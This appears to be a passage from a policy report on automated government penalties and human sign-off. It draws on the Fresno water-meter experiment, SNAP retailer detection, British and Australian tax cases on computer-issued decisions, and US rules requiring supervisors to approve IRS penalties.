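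When inspectors draft the notices, an official has examined even the cases that end in discounted early payment. Under the fully automated procedure, however, early payment would be the one route on which no official ever examines the case. Early payment would also hide the system's errors. If a faulty data match produced a thousand wrong notices and 950 employers paid, the inspectorate would see 50 objections and might conclude that the match was 95 per cent accurate. An agency could avoid this by checking a random sample of paid cases, or by letting people keep the discount if they object promptly and in good faith.

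### Fresno's water meters

Fresno limits summer lawn watering to three nights a week. In the summer of 2016, 68 per cent of households broke the rules at least once, but the city's five part-time inspectors sanctioned 0.4 per cent of violations. Every single-family home already had a meter that transmitted readings every fifteen minutes. For *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) worked with the city to test the effects of using these meters for enforcement.

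Because a meter cannot distinguish a sprinkler from a shower, city officials presumed that a household using more than 300 gallons an hour was watering outdoors. If its use exceeded that threshold at a prohibited time, the household received a letter within days giving the time and the amount of water. It got a warning for the first month with a violation, a $50 fine for the second and a $100 fine for the third. The fine appeared on the next water bill. People had designed the rule and set the threshold, but a household had to call the city if it wanted someone to consider its own circumstances.

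The experiment ran from July to September 2018 and covered 88,904 households. The researchers randomly assigned each household to in-person or automated enforcement, and to fines at the full, half or quarter rate. They also randomly assigned each automated household a threshold of 300, 500 or 700 gallons, which made twelve groups. The control group, the largest with 45 per cent of households, kept the inspectors and the full fines.

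| Outcome | Effect of automated enforcement |
|---|---|
| Share of households fined | Rose from 0.1% to about 14% |
| Violations per household per month | Fell from 3.7 to 3.1 (17%) |
| Summer water use | Fell by about 3% |
| Households calling to complain or dispute | Rose by 1,102% |

The size of the fine made little difference to water use or to calls. Raising the threshold reduced both the water savings and the number of calls, so city officials had to weigh water savings against residents' anger when they set it. At the strictest threshold and full fines, households used 6.3 per cent less water, about twice the average saving.

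Browne and colleagues suspect that a permanent scheme would have had larger effects than the three-month pilot, since people would have had more reason to buy sprinkler timers or replace their lawns. Fresno suspended sanctions for twelve days in August to work through a backlog of calls, and it stopped issuing fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to allow more watering hours, halve the maximum fine, raise the threshold to 400 gallons and forbid fines based on meter readings.

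Because the type of enforcement was assigned at random, the experiment shows convincingly that automated enforcement caused the complaints. It cannot show whether people objected to the automation or to being caught, because the automated groups differed from the control group both in how violations were detected and in how likely detection was. Separating these explanations would have required another group, for example one in which the meters found every violation but an official reviewed each case and signed the letter.

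The available evidence is mixed. Under automation, the share of households fined rose about 140-fold while complaints rose about twelvefold, so there were far fewer complaints per fine. But among households that had received a warning, those under automated enforcement were about 50 per cent more likely to call. This comparison is weaker than the main results, because the few households that inspectors caught may have differed from the many that meters detected.

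Complaints are also a crude measure of legitimacy. Some callers objected to features of the experiment, such as a neighbour having a more generous threshold. Others alleged faulty meters or did not want the city to use their data, and many ended the call by asking for help with their sprinkler timer. Wealthier households and heavy water users made a disproportionate share of the extra calls, although households at all income levels cut their water use by similar percentages. The complaint figures would not include a poorer family that thought its fine unfair but paid it without calling.

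The experiment also did not measure wrongful fines. Browne and colleagues describe detection as perfect, which is true of readings above the threshold, but this does not show how often a burst pipe or some other indoor use pushed a household over it.

### Food-stamp retailers

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), still widely known as food stamps, helps people on low incomes buy groceries with an electronic card at authorised shops. Some shopkeepers commit "trafficking", typically by charging $100 to a card, handing over $50 in cash and keeping the rest. The card record shows a $100 purchase, just as it would if the shop had sold groceries.

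The Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service uses a program called ALERT to search these records for suspicious patterns. It may flag a shop for several purchases from one account in a short time, transactions that empty an account, many round amounts, or sums that are high for a shop of its size. At this stage ALERT picks out shops for staff to review. Staff then compare each shop with similar ones nearby and may look at its stock, layout and prices. The owner of a corner shop with one till, no trolleys and mostly cheap snacks will have trouble explaining a run of $150 purchases.

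If they still suspect trafficking, the agency sends the owner a charge letter that lists the transactions and describes the patterns. The owner has ten days to reply. An official then considers the reply and decides whether trafficking took place. This scheme therefore has case sign-off, and the sanction is not automated as this report uses the term. The federal statute expressly lets the agency rely on transaction reports and inconsistent redemption data, so an official can find trafficking even if no one saw cash change hands.

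The penalty is much heavier than in Spain or Fresno. Even a first trafficking violation normally means permanent disqualification, which can close a shop whose customers mostly pay with SNAP benefits. The agency can impose a fine instead only if the owner shows that the shop had an effective compliance programme. Disqualification takes effect when the owner receives the decision. If a reviewer or court later reverses it, the government does not have to compensate the owner for lost sales.

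An owner can ask for a review within the agency and then sue in court. The judge considers afresh whether the violation occurred, but the owner generally has to prove that it did not. The federal appeals court in Boston took this position in *Irobe v. Department of Agriculture* (2018) and upheld a disqualification based on transaction data. Owners often argue that families shop together, that customers without cars return several times a day, or that the shop sells expensive meat in bulk. These explanations may be true, but they rarely account for the particular transactions at issue. A small shop without itemised receipts may have no more specific evidence to offer.

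As with the regulator of 10,000 firms, a pattern that is rare among honest shops can still appear at many of them. The agency's choice of comparison shops also matters, since a halal butcher will look suspicious next to convenience stores. The official who signs the decision can correct for these problems only by asking what the honest explanation would look like in the data and whether the evidence in the file rules it out.

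### From the record to the breach

| Scheme | What the record shows | What someone must infer | When an official first looks at the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, if fully automated | The registration was late | The employer was at fault | At the final decision or after an objection; never, if the employer pays early |
| Fresno | Water use passed a threshold at a prohibited time | The water was going outdoors | After the household complains |
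| Food-stamp retailers | Purchases follow an unusual pattern | The shop gave cash for benefits | Before the charge letter |

Officials are involved earliest in the food-stamp scheme, which is sensible because its records are the weakest evidence of a violation. But in court the burden of proof falls on the shopkeeper, who has a harder time rebutting the records than people penalized under the other schemes. Someone who registered a worker on time may have a receipt that settles the matter, and a household with a burst pipe may have a plumber's bill. A shopkeeper has to reconstruct hundreds of ordinary sales, most of which left no trace except the records the agency finds suspicious.

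Lawmakers can sometimes remove the need for inference by rewriting the duty. *Obligations subject to automatized administrative monitoring* proposes a separate legal category for duties that software will police, so that drafters can build in safeguards from the start. Fresno could have banned using more than 300 gallons an hour at certain times, whatever the purpose. A meter reading above that limit would then have established the breach, though households with leaks would have needed an explicit exception. Díaz Rodríguez's suggestion to remove excuses for unregistered work follows the same logic. This approach would not work for trafficking, because a law against unusual purchase patterns would punish families for shopping together.

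## Who has legally made a decision that a computer issued?

British tax law has moved away from requiring an individual to make the decision. A tribunal held in 2017 that a human officer had to decide a penalty. Parliament later let the tax authority act by computer in its own name, and since 2024 the authority has not had to prove that any officer was involved. Australian statutes usually attribute a computer's decision to an office-holder, who may never have considered the case.

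### The "flesh and blood" officer

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, penalised a company called Khan Properties under section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970 for filing a tax return late. That section lets an authorised officer set a penalty at whatever amount "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". In 2017 the First-tier Tribunal, where tax appeals start, held that a "flesh and blood" human being must decide on such a penalty. A computer may then carry out the officer's instructions.

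According to Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*, a summary for tax advisers, the tribunal also wanted the officer's name on the notice because the company had to know where to address its appeal. The only name on it was "C.T. Services", which the tribunal thought unlikely to be a person. An extract from HMRC's systems manual showed that the computer issued these penalties automatically, so HMRC could not show that an authorised officer had made any decision.

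Other penalties had the same defect. In *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), a company won a First-tier Tribunal case over penalties for failing to file returns for three periods. The law firm RPC's *Expion* recounts that HMRC wrote that its computers had issued the penalties automatically, so it could not name anyone who had imposed them. HMRC could choose whether to impose a penalty under section 100, but if it did, an authorised officer had to make the determination.

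Both rulings depended on the wording of section 100. Late personal tax returns come under a 2009 law that fixes most of the amounts, and the judge in Khan Properties expressly excluded those penalties from his reasoning. In Donaldson (2016), an appeal court had already accepted that the 2009 law let HMRC rely on a general policy decision covering everyone more than three months late. According to Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual*, the court had considerable doubts about whether a computer could issue the required notice based on that policy, but did not need to decide the point.

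### Officers who set the criteria

HMRC penalised Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw under the 2009 law. Its penalties start at £100. Once a return is three months late, HMRC can add £10 a day, up to £900, and after six months it can add at least another £300. Nobody owes a penalty unless HMRC first gave them a notice to file, and the statute requires "an officer of the Board" to give that notice. The first judge cancelled both men's penalties because HMRC had not shown that a named officer gave the notices. He thought it significant that HMRC's standard notice used "we" instead of "I".

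In *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal reversed this, holding that an officer must have authorised the notice but that HMRC need not identify the officer. A police constable, for instance, could not lawfully demand a tax return, because a constable is not an HMRC officer.

HMRC officials explained the process in witness statements. A team of officers writes and updates the criteria for who must file. A computer then searches HMRC's database for people who meet the criteria, a few officers check 200 of the cases by hand, and a contractor posts the paper notices. The tribunal held that the officers had authorised the notices by deciding the criteria, even though a computer had applied them.

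This is close to system sign-off, except that the law did not require anyone to record or sign an approval. The manual check could show that the 200 people met the criteria, but not whether the criteria were sensible.

The ruling concerned the notice to file, which HMRC sends before anyone has done anything wrong. In *An officer and an automaton*, the barrister Gordon (2020) stressed that the tribunal had not permitted a fully automated process, since the notice still needed an officer's authority. Gordon was uneasy about computers issuing penalties without proper human supervision.

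A formula also could not settle whether Shaw had a reasonable excuse, which would have spared him the penalty under the 2009 law. Shaw had tried to file online well before the deadline, but his return stayed in draft because he had not re-entered his login details at the end, and HMRC's warnings went to his spam folder. The tribunal rejected this excuse, a decision Gordon thought was too strict.

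### Parliament changes the rule

On 31 October 2019, shortly before the hearing in Rogers and Shaw, the government announced a law to put HMRC's automated notices "beyond doubt". HMRC argued in a technical note that deciding each case individually would be impractical, costly or unnecessary. It also said the change would place no new obligations on taxpayers.

Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* allows HMRC to do anything an officer can do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Anything done this way has the same effect as if an officer had done it, even where the power belongs to a particular kind of officer. The section's examples include determining penalties under section 100, the power at issue in Khan Properties.

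Parliament also made the section apply as if it had always been in force. The only exception is for taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020 and whose win still stood on that date.

Gordon had supported a change in the law but urged Parliament to apply it only to future notices, because of its effect on taxpayers' human rights. The law firm Travers Smith called it draconian to defeat appeals that taxpayers had lodged before the government announced its plan. The firm saw little harm in automating fixed penalties, but it was worried because section 103 is broad enough to cover penalties whose amount depends on mitigating circumstances, and HMRC has no statutory duty to consult before automating them. As far as the firm knew in 2020, HMRC was not yet doing so.

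This breadth makes it unclear whose opinion counts when a computer sets the amount, because section 100 still refers to the amount that is right in an officer's opinion. The people who wrote the criteria may have had views about typical cases, but they did not consider the individual taxpayer.

### What the Court of Appeal decided in Marano

Peter Marano missed the deadline for his 2012–13 tax return. HMRC charged him £100 in February 2014 and further penalties later. In March 2017 it assessed him for £5,744,219 of tax and added £574,422 for lateness. He appealed and required HMRC to prove that its notices complied with the statutes.

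HMRC's evidence consisted mainly of a microfiche record and a screenshot of Marano's account. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that HMRC staff must have designed the programs, reasoning that otherwise someone had hacked the computer or the computer was writing its own programs. The Upper Tribunal found this inference unsafe on appeal, because there was no evidence even of whose computers had produced the records. Marano would have won if section 103 had not existed.

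Marano lost in the Court of Appeal because the three judges in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) agreed that section 103 had removed the need to prove an officer's involvement. Gordon, who now represented Marano, had argued that an officer still had to make the initial decision and that the section only let a computer finish the paperwork. An older provision already worked that way for tax assessments.

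Lady Justice Asplin rejected this reading in the lead judgment. She reasoned that Parliament would have amended the older provision if it had wanted to extend it. Instead, Parliament had provided that HMRC's act has the same effect as an officer's, so in her view taxpayers could not demand proof that an officer had acted. The exception for earlier rulings supported her view, because Parliament would have had no reason to protect taxpayers who had already won on this point if everyone else could still raise it.

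HMRC therefore has to prove only that a notice came from HMRC, which Marano had never disputed.

In the judgment, Asplin said that the court was not deciding whether section 103 would allow "a fully automated process in which there is no human involvement". Later, while explaining what "HMRC" means in the section, she wrote that it "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence".

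Whiscombe (2024), in *Q&A*, a commentary for tax professionals, links the two remarks with the word "thus" and concludes that decisions by AI would require a further change in the law. This may well be right, but the judgment is less definite. The court did not need the remark about AI to reach its result, because both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves. A later court would probably be free to disagree with that remark.

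Asplin also did not define artificial intelligence. Under her remark, a program that compares a filing date with a deadline is plainly permitted, and a language model that chooses the size of a penalty is plainly not. A statistical model that flags cases above a threshold officers have approved is harder to classify.

Relying on the remark would also be difficult in practice. Asplin assumed that a department can act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers, but HMRC no longer has to show who those individuals were or what they decided. A taxpayer who suspected that an AI model had chosen their penalty would probably need to find evidence elsewhere.

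No later ruling appears to have settled how section 103 applies to AI. Ross Martin's *No late filing penalties for voluntary tax returns* describes a 2026 decision in which HMRC still had to prove that it had served the notice itself. HMRC had charged Gerrit Wals £4,500 for returns that arrived between 108 and 638 days after the normal filing dates, but it could not show that it had served notices to file. A 2019 law treats a voluntary return as the answer to a notice given on the day the return arrived. Wals therefore had three months from that day to file, so none of his returns could be late, and the tribunal cancelled the penalties.

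### Does a decision need a thought behind it?

An Australian court has held that a decision requires human thought, and in that case the requirement helped the tax authority. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, all of which he asked the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) to waive. An officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, typed some details into a template and had the letter sent without reading it.

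The letter, which bore a Deputy Commissioner's name, stated that the ATO would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on time. The ATO later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and it refused to waive more than a very small part of the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay but had reached no conclusion about the interest, so nobody had made the decision that the letter announced. He wrongly believed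 that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the majority's description of a decision was fair as a general account but might soon be "an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have looked at whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. The officer, Celantano, had been given the case, had authority over it and meant to send a letter. Kerr saw no difference between this and an officer who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy unread, missing a typing error.

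Kerr also warned that it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter by saying they had been thinking something else. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, given how much human and automated decision-making now depend on each other.

The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success. The institute's commentator found the debate about what counts as a decision intellectually interesting but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

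The ruling concerned one power to waive interest, and both sides accepted that using the power required a decision, so it does not establish that every penalty issued by a computer is void. A person fined by a computer could try extending the reasoning to argue that nobody decided anything, so there is nothing to pay. But the agency can use the same reasoning, as the ATO did, to avoid being bound by a letter it regrets, and it has most of the evidence about what its staff were thinking. Kerr's approach is fairer to people who have to act on official letters, because they can judge a letter only by what it says and who sent it.

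### Naming a decision-maker by statute

Australian legislators can avoid much of this difficulty with a deeming provision. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. The same Act contains the penalties of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements.

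The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance, updated in March 2026, turns this practice into general advice for agencies preparing new laws. A bill that authorises automated decisions must nominate a natural person, by position or title, to have ultimate responsibility for them. The bill typically does so by providing that a decision made by the automated system "is taken to be made by the nominated person". The nominated person is usually the minister or someone senior, such as the Secretary or chief executive, depending on who holds the decision-making power under the rest of the law.

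The guidance then weakens the rule by allowing the nominee to be the entity itself if it has its own legal personality, meaning that it can sue and be sued in its own name. Regulators are often set up this way, so a penalty could legally be the regulator's decision without the law naming any human as responsible. Section 103 produces much the same result for HMRC. The guidance is also only a starting point for agencies and not official policy, so Parliament can still choose another arrangement.

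One office can be responsible for a decision while another controls the software. The National Health Act 1953, as published by the online legal database AustLII, allows the minister to arrange for computer programs to take certain administrative action, but the programs run "under the Secretary's control". Someone challenging the result might need answers from both the minister and the Secretary.

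Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act bans the full automation of discretionary decisions and allows other decisions to be fully automated only if a legal provision permits it. Data protection law separately limits decisions made solely by automated means.

Who made the decision matters less under the German rule, which allows full automation only where any official who applied the law correctly would reach the same result. The Australian guidance is more permissive because it does not rule out automating discretionary decisions. It tells agencies to seek advice before doing so and warns that parliamentary committees will examine whether software applies fixed criteria too inflexibly.

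### The decision-maker who never saw the case

A deeming provision helps the person affected by identifying whose decision to challenge, and that office-holder cannot reply that the computer acted alone. If the law treats a program's output as the Secretary's decision, it is also much harder for the Secretary to argue that no decision exists because nobody was thinking about the case, which is the argument that defeated Pintarich.

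Even this protection may have gaps. A deeming provision covers only decisions made by operating a program, and Celantano was a person using a template. To determine whether the provision applied, a court would have to decide which part of the letter came from the officer and which from the software.

The main objection is that the deemed decision-maker may know nothing about the case. This is more likely when that person is as senior as the Australian guidance recommends, because a department's Secretary has the power to fix or withdraw a faulty program but will almost never open an individual file. A deeming provision gives a decision legal authority and makes someone answerable for the result, but an attributable decision also needs reasons, which the provision cannot supply if nobody had any.

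How much this matters depends on the penalty. The deemed decision-maker can easily give full reasons for the registry's 200-euro late-filing penalty. If the program used the wrong deadline, the company knows whom to challenge, and that person can have the program corrected.

Suppose the law treats a program's finding that a taxi operator is unfit as the chief executive's decision. If the operator asks why an old fraud conviction outweighed years of good service, the chief executive has to ask staff to work out an answer afterwards. Their answer may be good, but it would be a new judgement about the case, not the reason he was suspended. Attributing the finding to the chief executive also does not make it lawful. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that automated systems must still meet administrative law's standards of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency, so a court could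 set the decision aside if the program ignored something the law required the chief executive to consider.

Defenders of deeming provisions can reply that ministers have long answered for decisions they never saw. In Carltona (1943), a wartime dispute over a requisitioned factory, the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. The minister remains answerable to Parliament for what they do. British benefits law applies the same idea to software. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, *Use of computers*, allows the minister's decisions to be made by an officer acting under the minister's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

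This is a good reply to the complaint that the named person did not personally decide. Public law has never generally required the named person to do so, and the Deputy Commissioner whose name was on Pintarich's letter had not handled his case either. The reply is incomplete, though, because the traditional arrangement assumes that some official considered the matter before the minister took responsibility for it. When software decides alone, there may be no such official. The benefits law comes closer than section 103 to filling this gap because it requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation. But an officer can keep a program running reliably without judging whether its rules are fair.

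The comparison with ministers works best where officials have considered the type of case in advance and the facts of the individual case add little. In Rogers and Shaw, HMRC produced evidence of this, including which team wrote the criteria and the size of the manual check. Since Marano, it no longer needs such evidence to defend a notice or a penalty. American tax law, by contrast, requires a supervisor's written approval for some penalties.

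## What happened when a statute required a supervisor's written approval?

Since 1998, American tax law has required an IRS supervisor to approve many penalties individually and in writing, and courts have thrown out penalties because the approval was late or missing. But the rule exempts penalties that software calculates on its own, and there is no good evidence that it has made the other penalties fairer or more accurate.

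### The rule and its exception

Congress added section 6751(b) to the Internal Revenue Code as part of a 1998 law that gave taxpayers new protections against the IRS. The section bars the IRS from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who made the "initial determination" personally approved it in writing. A designated higher official can approve it instead. Assessment formally records what a taxpayer owes and allows the IRS to start collecting.

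The IRS's proposed regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2023), recount that the Senate Finance Committee wanted the IRS to impose penalties only "where appropriate and not as a bargaining chip". An agent who threatens a 20 per cent penalty and then offers to drop it can push a taxpayer into accepting a disputed tax bill. A supervisor who has to approve the penalty may refuse to back the threat.

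Penalties for filing late, paying late and underpaying estimated tax need no approval, nor does any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". Congress did not define that phrase.

Exempt penalties far outnumber the rest. In fiscal year 2023 the IRS imposed 38.2 million income tax penalties on individuals, estates and trusts, according to *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence* (2024) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and recommends changes in the law. More than 98 per cent of these penalties were of four types that the IRS generally imposes electronically. Software also proposes some of the remaining penalties, which number roughly 600,000.

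### How software proposes a penalty

Employers, banks and other payers send the IRS records of what they paid people. The Automated Underreporter program (AUR) compares these records with each person's tax return. If income seems to be missing, the program can generate a notice proposing more tax and a penalty. If the taxpayer does not respond within 30 days, the program generates a notice of deficiency, which gives them 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. If they miss that deadline, the IRS assesses the tax and the penalty.

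AUR can propose two penalties, each 20 per cent of the underpaid tax. The first is for a substantial understatement, which for an individual means more than the greater of $5,000 or 10 per cent of the correct tax. A program can calculate this. The second is for negligence, which the tax code defines to include failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply. AUR proposes it when the records suggest that someone has, for the second year in a row, left income reported by a third party off their tax return.

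If the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the tax behind it and an employee considers the challenge, the exception no longer applies and a supervisor must approve the penalty. A request for more time does not end the exception. The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), the final version of the regulations, includes an example in which a taxpayer gets an extension but never sends a substantive reply, and the penalty still needs no approval.

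### A penalty with no one to supervise

Craig and Maria Walquist left $1,215 of unemployment benefit off their 2014 tax return and claimed a baseless deduction of $87,648. An IRS program that handles audits by post calculated that they owed $13,832 in tax and a $2,766 penalty for substantial understatement. It generated a letter in July 2017 and, when they did not reply, a notice of deficiency in August. No IRS examiner reviewed the penalty before the notice went out.

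In the U.S. Tax Court's *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (2019), Judge Lauber held that a penalty determined by a program without human review is "automatically calculated" and so exempt from the statute's approval requirement. A formula settled both whether the penalty applied and how much it was, and he found it hard to imagine what the exception could cover if it did not cover this. The statute also requires approval from the supervisor of the "individual" who determined the penalty, and no individual had determined this one. The Walquists represented themselves and lost. A commentator in Tax Notes' *Automatically Generated Penalties Do not Require Managerial Approval* (2019) regretted that they had not engaged with the case, but thought the result would almost certainly have been the same if they had.

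Under the ruling, a supervisor must approve a penalty that an employee proposes, but nobody has to approve the same penalty if software proposes it. The 2024 regulations keep this distinction.

| How the penalty arises | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| An employee proposes it | A supervisor |
| Software proposes it and the taxpayer does not challenge it | Nobody |
| Software proposes it, the taxpayer challenges it and an employee considers the challenge | A supervisor |
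| Software proposes it, the taxpayer challenges it and no employee considers the challenge | Nobody |

Lauber argued that this fits the purpose of the law, because a penalty that no human has reviewed can hardly be a bargaining chip. He was right about bargaining, but the Senate committee also wanted the IRS to impose penalties only where they were appropriate. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case, now relies on this broader purpose, citing an appeals court's view that approval is also a check against erroneous penalties. Software can produce erroneous penalties even when no one is using them to bargain.

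In the Walquists' case, the program calculated tax on all the income in the third-party records without allowing for what the couple had reported. The IRS conceded this in its answer to their petition and reduced the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444. If the Walquists had not gone to court, they would probably have been liable for the higher amounts.

It is unclear whether a supervisor would have caught the mistake. Testing the program beforehand might have caught it, but section 6751(b) does not require anyone to sign off on the program either.

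### Can software find negligence?

Lauber's reasoning is much less convincing for negligence penalties. The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that determining negligence requires examining a taxpayer's state of mind, what they did to comply and why they did it. AUR checks only whether a third party reported income that is missing from the return. It cannot detect whether the payer sent the taxpayer's copy to an old address or made an error in the record.

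The IRS relies on a Treasury regulation under which leaving out income that a payer reported strongly indicates negligence. In 2007 its lawyers went further, advising that even one omission justifies the penalty if no other evidence suggests that the taxpayer took care. But a program that checks only payment records cannot determine whether such evidence exists. Omitting income two years in a row suggests carelessness, though a payer that reports the wrong amount one year could easily repeat the mistake the next.

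Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, but under the automated process they have to contact the IRS first. If they don't respond, nobody considers whether they were at fault, as in Spain's planned scheme for fining employers. The service points out that people may have moved, missed the deadline or accepted the extra tax without realising that they also had to reply to avoid the penalty.

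A taxpayer who replies promptly may still be penalized without a supervisor's approval. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that the IRS sometimes receives a reply on time but fails to process it before imposing the penalty, and that this often happens to lower-income taxpayers. A commenter on the draft regulations warned that the exception would still cover these cases. The IRS answered that its policy of giving evidence full and fair consideration should prevent them, and that if no employee considered the reply, there would be no individual whose supervisor could approve the penalty. This is a fair reading of the statute, but it means that the IRS doesn't need a supervisor's approval when it fails to read a taxpayer's reply.

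In a response published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS defended its computer-generated negligence penalties by citing the statutory exception and a 2020 Tax Court decision. That may show the practice is lawful, but it does not explain how a program can tell whether someone made a reasonable attempt to comply. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants Congress to require an employee to determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor to approve it.

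### When approval comes too late

Much of the litigation over penalties that employees propose has been about when the supervisor must approve them. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Clarify That Supervisory Approval Is Required Under IRC § 6751(b) Before Proposing* (2024) attributes this to an apparent drafting error. The statute requires the supervisor to approve the "initial determination of such assessment", but nobody "determines" an assessment, which is a bookkeeping entry.

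In 2016 the Tax Court held that a supervisor could approve a penalty at any time before assessment. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in Chai (2017). It reasoned that approval is meaningful only while the supervisor can still refuse. That power ends when the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, because from then on either the Tax Court decides on the penalty or the IRS must assess it. The court therefore required the supervisor to approve the penalty by the date of the notice.

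Chai also made written approval part of what the IRS must prove to defend a penalty. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament relieved the tax authority of having to show that any officer was involved.

The Tax Court followed Chai and then moved the deadline earlier. In 2019 it required approval before the agent sent a letter proposing penalties and offering an appeal within the agency. In 2020 it required approval before the IRS formally told the taxpayer that it had decided on a penalty. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Chairman's Mark of the "Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act"* (2026) describes Beland (2021), in which a fraud penalty failed this test because the supervisor signed two days after an agent gave the taxpayers a report at a meeting on 19 August 2015.

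An early deadline makes sense if the aim is to prevent bargaining, because an agent can use a penalty as a threat as soon as the taxpayer hears about it. But the statute does not mention communication with the taxpayer. Appeals courts rejected the Tax Court's test in 2022, 2023 and 2025. In their view, the supervisor can approve a penalty until it is assessed or until the supervisor can no longer refuse it, whichever comes first.

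This disagreement decided Stanley and Zmira Battat's case. On 28 November 2011, an agent sent them a letter proposing a penalty. Her acting supervisor approved it ten days later, more than four months before the notice of deficiency. The Tax Court threw out the penalty in 2021 because the approval came after the letter. It later reinstated the penalty on the same facts because the appeals court responsible for the case had rejected its test. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the couple's challenge to the $345,000 penalty, according to Law360's *Stanley Battat, et ux., Petitioners v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026).

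### What the 2024 regulations accept

The regulations apply to penalties assessed from 23 December 2024, and they largely adopt the later deadlines. A supervisor must approve a penalty by the day the IRS mails a notice of deficiency that includes it. If IRS lawyers first raise the penalty in the Tax Court, their supervisor must approve it by the day they ask the court to impose it. For penalties that the Tax Court cannot review before assessment, the supervisor can give approval at any time before the assessment.

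In one of the IRS's examples, an agent proposes a penalty, the taxpayer signs an agreement to pay it, and the supervisor approves it only afterward. If the agent used the penalty as a bargaining chip, the bargain would be complete before the supervisor approved the penalty.

The IRS replies that an earlier deadline would not prevent bargaining either, since an agent could make the threat orally. It also says that no commenter gave a specific example of bargaining and that no court has ever found one. *Courts and Congress say IRS must approve civil tax penalties in writing*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case, claims that the IRS has often used penalties as bargaining chips, but it cites no cases. A taxpayer who gave in to such a threat would have little reason to go to court, so the lack of court findings is weak evidence that bargaining doesn't happen.

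The regulations also allow approval in any written form, including an email, if the circumstances show that the supervisor meant to approve the penalty. The approval needs no signature or particular words. A supervisor can approve a penalty by signing a cover memo that sends the file to the appeals office. Commenters asked for digital signatures with automatic timestamps, which would have made it easier to prove who approved what and when. The IRS agreed that these might be good practice but refused to require them, because a missed formality could invalidate a penalty that the taxpayer deserved.

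The supervisor does not have to write down any reasons, and can approve a penalty that was their own idea. In one example, a supervisor emails an agent to "add a section 6662(d) penalty if the math checks out". The agent checks the facts, agrees and puts the penalty in her report. Under the rule, the agent counts as having proposed the penalty, so her supervisor can approve it.

The U.S. Tax Court case *Computer Sciences Corporation* concerned a penalty of about $45.6 million. According to The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written supervisory approval requirement for penalty*, the company argued that the supervisor had not "meaningfully" reviewed the agent's recommendation because he had not considered whether the company had a reasonable basis for its tax position. It asked the court to apply the general federal standard for reviewing agency action, which would have required the supervisor to show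 reasoned decision-making. In October 2025 the court held that this standard does not apply to these approvals and that the IRS had satisfied section 6751(b).

An approval can therefore be valid even if nobody can tell what the supervisor considered. One practical argument for this rule is that without it, companies with large tax bills could question supervisors about their thinking in every case. But under the rule, a signed form is poor evidence of careful review.

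Congress is considering stricter rules on when supervisors must approve penalties. In 2024 the Treasury asked it to abolish nearly all the remaining approval requirements, a plan the Taxpayer Advocate Service criticised in *Treasury FY 2025 Green Book Proposes to Essentially Eliminate Written Supervisory Approval* (2024). The House instead passed the *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act*, which would require approval before the IRS sends the taxpayer anything in writing about the penalty, and would define the immediate supervisor as the person to whom the employee actually reports.

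In July 2026 the Senate Finance Committee approved a broader bill almost unanimously, as Accounting Today's *Senate committee passes Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act* reported. The bill would require a supervisor's approval before the IRS issues a notice that proposes a penalty and allows an appeal. A supervisor would also have to approve bans on claiming certain tax credits, even when software calculates the ban. The bill appears to keep the exception for computer-generated negligence penalties.

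### Did approval improve decisions?

There seems to be no public count of penalties that failed because approval was missing or late. Some of them were probably deserved. In Becker (2018), the Tax Court called the taxpayer's fraud "evident" and said it would normally have upheld the penalty, but the IRS had not obtained approval in time. The IRS said in 2023 that the Tax Court had not found bargaining in any case where it struck out a penalty under section 6751(b).

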